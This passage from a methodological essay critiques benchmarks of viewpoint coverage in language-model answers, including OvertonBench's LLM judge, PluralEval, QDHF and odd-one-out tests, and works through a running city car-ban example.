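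In principle, a view is covered if most of its holders feel represented, but the average rating is a stricter test. Ratings of 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2 average 3.8, so the group counts as uncovered even though three of its five members feel fully represented.

The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 highest and Gemma 3 27B lowest. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight responses covers it, the score rises to 0.69.

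That pooled figure is the closest equivalent to coverage for an archive, where one good answer per viewpoint is enough. But taking the best of many noisy averages inflates the result. If each answer had a 5% chance of reaching an average of 4 by luck, the chance of at least one doing so would be 34% with eight answers and 98% with 80. An auditor could use one set of residents to find the most promising answer for each viewpoint and a second set to check it.

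### Viewpoints held by one person

Some of the groups are tiny. On the question about gay conversion therapy, the software found 13 groups, and the published percentages are consistent with a total of 61 participants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two groups, which together held 82% of the participants, or 50 people. That leaves 11 people in the other 11 groups, or one person per group.

On the same question, o4-mini covered five groups with 53 people. Its coverage was 0.38, compared with Claude's 0.15, and the whole difference came from three individuals. Each may hold a distinct view, but may also have voted carelessly.

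Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer evidence that the groups are meaningful. On average, people approved 85% of the statements by other members of their own group and 49% of those by people outside it. Some of this gap is expected because the software formed the groups from the same votes. Hiding some of the votes during grouping and then trying to predict them would be a fairer test. The 85% excludes one-person groups, which have no other members whose statements could be approved.

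Group size also affects the ratings, because one enthusiastic person can lift a group of one above the threshold, while a large group needs many satisfied members. On the weighted score, a hypothetical model that covered only the largest group for every question would score 0.52, higher than seven of the eight real models. According to the paper, this is because people who share a viewpoint don't always agree on whether a response represents it. An auditor should therefore report coverage with and without the one-person groups.

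### What the correlation of 0.88 measures

Repeating the survey for every new model would be slow, so the researchers tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings. For each prediction, they gave this judge the participant's written opinion and ratings of the other seven responses. The test used only the 15 political questions, which account for roughly 7,200 ratings.

| Prediction method | Average error (points) | Rank correlation with actual ratings |
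|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Average of the participant's other seven ratings | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| The participant's rating of the most similar response | 0.72 | 0.59 |

A simple average does nearly as well as the judge, so the judge's success may depend more on how generously each participant rates than on the response itself. In a pilot with 250 ratings, the same model with the same type of prompt predicted 54% exactly and was off by an average of 1.4 points on the rest.

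The headline figure is much higher, a rank correlation of 0.88 with human scores, but it compares rankings of eight models, not single ratings. The researchers replaced one model's human ratings with the judge's predictions and ranked the models again, repeating this for each model, then averaged the eight correlations. The other seven models apparently kept their human ratings each time, since repeating the calculation that way from the published scores gives 0.89.

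This procedure makes a high figure almost inevitable, because seven of the eight models are always in the right order relative to one another. If the eighth moves by *m* places, *m* other models each shift by one, and the correlation is

1 − 6 × (*m*² + *m*) ÷ 504

In its worst mistake, the judge moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet from seventh place to second, and the correlation was still 0.64. A judge that put the replaced model in a random place would get an average correlation of 0.84, and one that always put it fourth, without reading anything, would average 0.91.

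A harder test is to rank all eight models by the judge's scores alone. The published scores give a correlation with the human scores of about 0.26. Claude, which the judge ranks first, accounts for most of the shortfall, and without it the correlation is 0.68. The judge scored Claude 0.10 too high, which is a large error because the human scores of all eight models on these questions span only 0.14. Eight models are too few for either correlation to be precise, but neither justifies as much confidence in the judge as 0.88 would.

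Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge as a cheap first filter, then running a human study of the four to six best candidates. Three of the judge's top four models were also in the human raters' top four. Picking four models at random would get two right on average, so the filter may help, but eight models are too few to show how much.

### A correct ranking can hide missing viewpoints

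Suppose the judge also predicts the average ratings for the car-ban response:

| Viewpoint | Residents' average | Judge's prediction | Covered, by residents | Covered, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the air | 4.4 | 4.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Shops need cars | 3.6 | 4.1 | No | Yes |
| Exempt disabled drivers | 4.1 | 3.7 | Yes | No |
| Only at weekends | 2.5 | 2.8 | No | No |

Coverage is 50% either way, so the judge's score is exactly right even though the judge is wrong about two of the four viewpoints. If its errors cancelled out like this for every model, it would rank the models perfectly, but its judgments about whether a response includes the shopkeepers' view would be no more accurate than chance.

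OvertonBench does not report how often the judge and the participants agree about individual groups. The judge's errors average 0.66 points per rating, and in a group of 18 they would partly cancel out if they were independent. In a group of one, predicting 3 instead of 4 is enough to change the result. An auditor who needs to know which viewpoints are missing should compare the two "covered" columns directly and compute nominal alpha for them, as for cells in an archive.

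The human rankings also depend on the questions. On the political questions, o4-mini scored highest and DeepSeek V3 lowest, but on the everyday questions, DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last. In an earlier workshop version with 100 participants and 30 questions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues ranked o4-mini first overall. A city official could not rely on these rankings to choose a model for a consultation on cars.

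### A new prompt without a new check

The human ratings support the judge only for the question the participants answered. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to present several perspectives in one response and used OvertonBench as an outside test, but they changed what the judge had to decide.

In the original prompt, the judge estimates whether a participant would feel that the whole response represents their view. Fu and colleagues argue that this favours responses that take one side and disadvantages models trained to present many. They instead ask the judge whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the participant's opinion.

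The two questions can have very different answers. A supporter of the car ban who reads a response with one paragraph on clean air and five on other views might give it 2 for representing her and 5 for including her view. Both questions are reasonable, but the 28,992 human ratings measure only how well a response represents the rater.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the change alters what "representation" means, and they treat the result as an adjusted setting, not a replacement for the original benchmark. But they don't report checking the new prompt with people. The human cross-validation they mention was for a different judge, which scores responses for qualities such as clarity and depth.

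Along with the prompt, the judge model changed from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it scored all 60 questions instead of only the 15 political ones. The printed prompt also leaves out the participant's ratings of other responses. In OvertonBench's pilot, Flash had an average error of 0.64 points when given those ratings and the participant's written opinion, and 0.94 when given only the opinion.

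With the new prompt, the trained version of Qwen3-8B scored 0.428, compared with 0.337 for the untrained model when it was told to cover several perspectives. The improvement may be real, but the trained models' sample responses introduce each view with phrases such as "from the perspective of happiness", which could help a judge find a match without making readers feel better represented. The scores also can't be compared with the 0.35 to 0.41 from human ratings.

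A new check needn't repeat the whole survey. An auditor could show a few hundred people responses from both versions of the model, and ask half of them the old question and half the new one. The results would show how much the wording changes people's ratings, whether the judge's ratings change in the same way, and whether its errors favour one version of the model. It also makes sense to run a new check after any change to the judge or the information it receives.

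### Viewpoints taken from Reddit

Existing online discussions of contested questions are a cheaper source of viewpoints than a survey. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) use about 1,200 Reddit threads. Their method, PluralEval, breaks the comments into separate claims, groups similar ones, and tests whether a model's response covers them. They found that coverage fell when the user revealed a personal belief, because the models adapted their responses to it.

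PluralEval and OvertonBench both measure the share of human viewpoints that a response represents, but only OvertonBench asks the people who hold those viewpoints. In PluralEval, software uses entailment to match claims to the response, as in the healthcare test of EthosAgents. A response could therefore get credit for a claim even if the claim's supporters would reject how the response states it.

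One of the paper's peer reviewers questioned whether the matching was reliable, and Mundada and colleagues replied that they had run a human evaluation of it and that their findings held. The area chair, who summarised the reviews, also wanted evidence that higher PluralEval scores correspond to what people perceive as pluralism. A check of the matching shows only whether a claim appears in a response, and readers may still find that response one-sided because of its tone or emphasis.

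Breaking up the comments can introduce errors before matching begins. *PERSPECTRA* found that language models overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text and misclassify concessions, such as "The ban will hurt some shops, but it's worth it." Suppose a thread contains 12 distinct positions and a response covers nine of them, or 75%. If the model splits the other three into nine, measured coverage drops to 9 out of 18, or 50%, although the response hasn't changed.

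Reddit's users are also disproportionately male, as another reviewer pointed out. Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform.

### Whose perception counts

Wu and Bodhwani argue that the people who judge a perspective reasonable determine whose range of opinion a benchmark measures, so it should name its population. A national sample suits a question about gun law, but for the car ban, the relevant people are the city's residents and the commuters and shopkeepers it would affect.

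A random sample can miss rare views even when it is drawn from the right population. If 2% of residents hold a view, a sample of 60 has a 30% chance of including none of them, and if 1% hold it, the chance is 55%. The view would then be missing from the list, so no response could lose points for ignoring it. An auditor can deliberately recruit people who hold known minority views, but should leave these extra people out of the weighted score because counting them would overstate how common those views are.

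Researchers can also ask raters about bias instead of representation. For the Model Slant dataset, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had people compare pairs of responses for political slant. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared neutrality with viewpoint coverage for seven models on the 15 questions the two datasets share. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between neutrality and coverage.

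With seven models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 0.5, so the relationship could easily be due to chance. The distinction is still sound, because a bland response can seem neutral to both parties while leaving out what most people on either side think.

Slant ratings should also be broken down by the raters' politics. If Democrats thought a response leaned right and Republicans thought it leaned left by the same amount, the average would be zero, as it would for a response everyone found neutral. Predictions of people's ratings need the same breakdown. The OvertonBench judge's average error differed between political groups by more than chance would explain, although party accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in the errors.

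The best argument for asking people whether a response represents their own view is that they can recognise a caricature of it. Suppose a response says, "Some people oppose the ban because they can't bear to walk." A trained coder with a checklist might tick "opposition to the ban", and a supporter of the ban might think the sentence fair, but the shopkeepers who oppose it would not. Outsiders may also be poor at guessing how others will react. In OvertonBench's pilot, one of the experimenters tried to predict 300 ratings, and when the experimenter and the judge differed in accuracy, the judge was closer 64% of the time. However, one person's guesses are weak evidence of how well trained coders could do.

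One reason to use neutral coders is that people who hold a view may be influenced by more than whether the response represents it. Someone may give a low rating because the response also presents the other side fairly, or a high one because it is friendly. Groups may also use the scale differently, so a strict group could need a better response to reach an average of 4. Coders can apply one written definition to every viewpoint, point to the sentence that expresses it, and look for views that nobody in the sample holds. But training doesn't guarantee that coders will agree. The three POLI-SHIFT annotators belonged to the same research team and still seem to have differed over what counted as neutral.

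Coders are therefore better able to judge whether a view is present, while people who hold the view are better able to judge whether the response represents it fairly. An auditor who uses both groups should keep their results separate, because each kind of disagreement points to a different problem. If coders find a view that its holders say is missing, the response probably distorts the view or makes it hard to notice. If the holders feel represented but coders can't find the view, the response may be so vague that readers see their own opinion in it. The alternative annotator test can't resolve these disagreements, because it assumes that all the raters are answering the same question.

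## Asking people which answers are alike instead of how to label them

OvertonBench avoided value labels by grouping people who voted alike, but it took 1,208 participants. An auditor can avoid labels with fewer people by showing raters several answers and asking which are alike. Raters can do this without learning what the auditor means by "fairness" or "equality".

### Learning the axes of an archive from comparisons

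*Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (QDHF; Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used comparisons to build archives of robot movements and images. An evaluator looks at three items and decides whether the second or third is more like the first. From many such choices, a program learns to place every item on a map with two axes, which MAP-Elites uses as its grid. QDAIF, a method from the same period, instead sorted texts into categories that its researchers had chosen.

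The program starts with a list of numbers describing each item, such as 512 numbers from a vision model for an image, and learns to compress the list into two coordinates. For each set of three, or triplet, it calculates a penalty:

penalty = margin + distance to the item judged more similar − distance to the other item

A negative penalty counts as zero. Suppose the margin is 0.5, the more similar item is 0.8 away from the first, and the other is 1.1 away. The order is right, but the gap of 0.3 is smaller than the margin, so the penalty is 0.5 + 0.8 − 1.1 = 0.2. Training adjusts the compression to minimize the total penalty over all triplets.

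QDHF collects a quarter of its comparisons at each of four points in the first half of the search, because comparisons of the poor early items are a bad guide to the later ones. On a simulated robot arm, this gave a final archive with a QD score of 56.4 out of 100, while collecting all the comparisons at the start gave 31.8.

### Where the comparisons came from

A program, rather than human raters, made the 1,000 judgments about robot arms by calculating which arms ended in the closest positions. Because these positions could be calculated, Ding and colleagues could also re-sort the solutions by their true positions. The search had reached 77.3% of the cells at some point, but the final archive covered only 59.9%. The learned map had evidently put some arms with different positions in the same cell, which could hold only one.

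The researchers also held back some of the simulated judgments and measured how often the map predicted them correctly. Accuracy and QD score were strongly correlated as the number of judgments varied, so they propose using accuracy to decide when there is enough feedback. In this test, though, the same arm positions determined both the judgments and the score. A map meant to capture opinions could predict readers' choices very accurately because both the map and the choices reflected tone.

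They reversed some of the judgments at random to imitate careless raters. The second column below shows how often two people would agree, calculated by assuming that each independently makes mistakes at the same rate as the reversals.

| Judgments reversed | Agreement between two such raters | Coverage of final archive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 59.9% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 58.7% |
| 10% | 82% | 47.2% |
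| 20% | 68% | 37.9% |

Even the last figure is well above the 19% to 20% that methods without similarity judgments achieved. But coverage was about a fifth lower here with agreement at 82%, a level that would look respectable in most studies of text.

For images, the comparisons came from DreamSim, a model trained on 20,000 triplets that people had judged. QDHF learned its measure of similarity from 10,000 of DreamSim's predictions, so the measure came indirectly from people who had judged other images. The method did worse on the prompt "an image of urban downtown", where the differences between its day and night scenes weren't obvious. Ding and colleagues suspect that DreamSim doesn't generalise well to cityscapes.

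People did judge the results. In a blind study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, workers saw two grids of 16 images for each of 100 prompts. One grid came from QDHF and the other from the image generator Stable Diffusion without the search. Fifty workers evaluated each prompt, for one cent per evaluation:

| | QDHF | Stable Diffusion | Cannot determine |
|---|---|---|---|
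| More diverse | 66.7% | 24.8% | 8.6% |
| Preferred | 58.4% | 31.9% | 9.7% |

This is better evidence than the paper's automatic measure of diversity, which came from DreamSim, the model that had guided the search. However, the paper's example grids favour QDHF, because they show images spaced evenly across its archive beside the Stable Diffusion images that best matched the prompt. Asking the second question separately was also useful. For the prompt about an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, most workers found QDHF's images more diverse, but more than half preferred the other set.

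### Finding the intruder

In an odd-one-out test, a rater sees several answers from one group and an intruder from another, and tries to pick the intruder. Majer and colleagues used this test in their 2026 study of book reviews, with GPT-4.1 as the rater. Software had grouped sentences from the reviews by their embeddings. GPT-4.1 received four sentences from one group and one from another, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

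| GPT-4.1's accuracy | Intruder from a random group | Intruder from the closest group |
|---|---|---|
| Four most typical sentences | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Four random sentences | 77.4% | 72.4% |

Choosing random sentences instead of typical ones lowered accuracy by 17 to 22 percentage points, while moving the intruder closer lowered it by at most five. The groups are therefore fairly distinct when judged by their typical sentences, but their less typical sentences fit them loosely. The lower row is the better guide for an archive, because its elites are chosen for quality and may not be typical of their cells.

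One of the errors is especially relevant to stance. A group about lists of recommended books contained "Read this book before you die" and a complaint from a reader who wasn't sure why the book was on so many lists. GPT-4.1 picked the complaint as the intruder, although it belonged to the group. The researchers blame the grouping, which put opposite sentiments together because they shared a topic. An embedding could also group answers for and against a car ban because they all mention shops.

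The test shows that a second model can largely recover groups made by the first, so the groups aren't arbitrary. It doesn't show that readers would notice them, because the two models may judge similarity in a way that people don't. An auditor could check by giving a few hundred of the same sets to people and comparing their choices with GPT-4.1's. If ten people guess at random on the same set, five or more will pick the intruder only about 3% of the time.

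The results also apply only to groups of sentences. Majer and colleagues define a reviewer's perspective by the mix of groups their review draws on, and readers might not recognise two reviews with similar mixes as expressing the same perspective.

### Both tests on the car-ban archive

Two answers in different cells may seem the same to readers. The judge files the first of these under fairness and the second under equality, both strongly for:

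- "Drivers fill the streets with fumes that everyone else has to breathe. Ban the cars."
- "People without cars have as much right to clean streets as drivers do. Ban the cars."

In a triplet test, the auditor shows readers a fairness answer and asks which is more similar to it, another fairness answer or an equality answer. Readers who see no difference between the two kinds of answer will choose the fairness answer about half the time. With 100 independent judgments on different triplets, anything from about 40 to 60 fairness choices is compatible with guessing, so 56 would be no evidence that readers see a difference, while 70 would be good evidence.

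The 80 elites form 246,480 possible triplets, so the auditor has to choose which ones to test. Neighbouring cells are the best place to start, since they are the most likely to be indistinguishable.

With triplets, the rater must choose even if all three answers make the same point or three unrelated ones. It therefore helps to ask about some pairs as well, with "same position" and "different position" as the options.

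Two answers in one cell may also seem different because of style. This one belongs with the fairness answers:

> Dear drivers, it's not you, it's your two tonnes of metal. Give everyone else a turn.

Suppose an odd-one-out test has three fairness answers, two solemn and one joking, and a solemn equality answer as the intruder. Many readers would pick the joke. The auditor might then conclude that the fairness cell contains two positions, when it contains one position in two styles. Asking raters to explain their choice in a few words would reveal the mistake.

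Low accuracy in this test can mean that two cells are too similar or that one cell is too mixed. Testing a distant intruder helps to tell which. If readers spot an answer that is strongly against the ban but miss the one about equality, the grid is probably too fine. If they miss both, the cell probably contains answers that don't belong together.

An archive has only one elite per cell, so the other answers must come from saved candidates. These should have different ancestors in the search, because raters could easily spot any intruder among near-copies that share a phrase.

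### Choosing the more varied of two sets

Readers can also compare whole sets of answers. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) asked five people with linguistic training to choose the more diverse set in each of 70 pairs. Each set had four sentences built from the same few words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". Some sets included paraphrases of their own sentences.

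Fleiss' kappa was 0.45, which means two people agreed on roughly 72% of pairs if people chose each side about equally often. GPT-4o matched a person's choice 80.6% of the time on average, which is close to the most that human error allows. If each person independently identified the truly more diverse set 84% of the time, two people would agree on about 72% of pairs, and even a perfect judge would match any one person only 84% of the time.

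When the researchers asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, it chose the second one 87% of the time, even though they had shuffled the order. They therefore had it score each set separately from 1 to 5, five times, and compared the averages. They assumed that people don't have this bias, but an auditor can easily shuffle the order for human raters too.

Zhang and colleagues then tested 12 automatic measures. Measures based on embeddings agreed well with GPT-4o's choices. Measures based on word overlap often gave high diversity scores to poor sentences, even random strings of words. In one example, a word-overlap measure rated four near-paraphrases about a couple walking their dog as more diverse than four sentences that described different situations. Because the comparison used GPT-4o's choices, which differed from a typical person's on about one pair in five, the study is only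 indirect evidence that the embedding measures match human perception.

The human check covered only well-written sets. Zhang and colleagues cite Tevet and Berant (2021), who found that people often confuse variety with quality. A set of polished answers about the car ban could seem more varied than a clumsy set with more positions, so raters should judge quality in a separate question.

Tevet and Berant also released sets of five responses written by crowdworkers, labeled as high or low diversity. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) used these sets to test a new measure, which separated high from low diversity less accurately than sentence embeddings did. An auditor could test raters with two similar sets, one that makes a single point about the car ban in five styles and one that makes five points in a single style. Raters who call the first set more varied are judging the wording.

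### Getting raters to judge the position

Style can especially distort comparisons between human and machine writing. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. When the embedding captured meaning, the average distance between essays was almost the same in both groups (0.825 for people and 0.824 for models). When it captured style, the average was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for models. Readers asked which collection is "more diverse" might well choose the human one for its style alone.

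In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) asked two graduate students to compare pairs of texts, including passages of Harry Potter fan fiction, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They told the students not to treat different wording alone as evidence that two texts were dissimilar. For fan fiction, the students rated style separately from four aspects of the content.

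Each pair matched a human passage with the closest model passage according to an embedding. The table gives the share of pairs that the students called "clearly similar", for 50 pairs that the embedding counted as a match and 50 that it didn't:

| | Match | No match |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 56% | 37% |
| Relationship between characters | 42% | 27% |
| Theme | 39% | 24% |
| Characters or setting | 35% | 12% |
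| Specific event | 22% | 6% |

Every figure is higher in the first column, so the embedding picked up content. But the matched passages were more often alike in style than in theme, and only about one in five described a clearly similar event. Part of the gap may be due to the questions, because two passages can share a style more easily than an event. A single question about similarity would not have shown the difference.

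Even with these instructions, the students agreed on only 74.4% of judgments across all the tasks, with a kappa of 0.49. When judging theme, one student found clear similarity 26 percentage points more often in matched pairs than in unmatched ones, while the other found it only four points more often.

A more specific definition of "different" may not change raters' answers much when the differences are obvious. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) had 22 people mark 105 pairs of responses as "same" or "different". Half used a general definition based on whether a user would find the responses meaningfully different. The other half used a definition for each type of task, which was "different views or perspectives" for advice and opinions. The two groups' majority votes had a correlation of 0.90, and alpha within each group was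 0.67.

For advice and opinions, people agreed 92% of the time. Their votes correlated at 0.79 with embedding distance and 0.69 with differences in vocabulary, and on every pair they matched the AI judges that had the specific definition. But there were only 15 such pairs, and the category includes questions as easy as what to buy for Mother's Day. Two of the three methods for producing the pairs also involved telling the model how its responses should differ. Answers about a car ban that share a style but differ in one reason would be a harder test.

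For the car-ban archive, the instruction could be: "Two answers are alike if a person who agrees with one would agree with the other for the same reason. Ignore length, tone and choice of words. If the writer is joking, go by what they mean." The auditor can then include triplets that set position against wording:

- **Reference:** "Ban the cars. Shops will cope, and children will breathe."
- **Same position:** "The documented harm to children's lungs justifies excluding private vehicles from the centre."
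- **Same style:** "Keep the cars. Shops will thrive, and children will cope."

Anyone who chooses the last answer as more similar is judging by wording. If many raters do so, the instruction needs to be clearer. If only a few do, their other judgments are worth rechecking.

A model can also rewrite every answer in the same plain style, so that half of the raters see the originals and the other half see the rewrites. If the two groups choose differently, style probably influenced the raters who saw the originals. Someone has to check each rewrite against its original, because a model that takes the line about ambulances and the tram literally would turn an objection to the ban into support for it.
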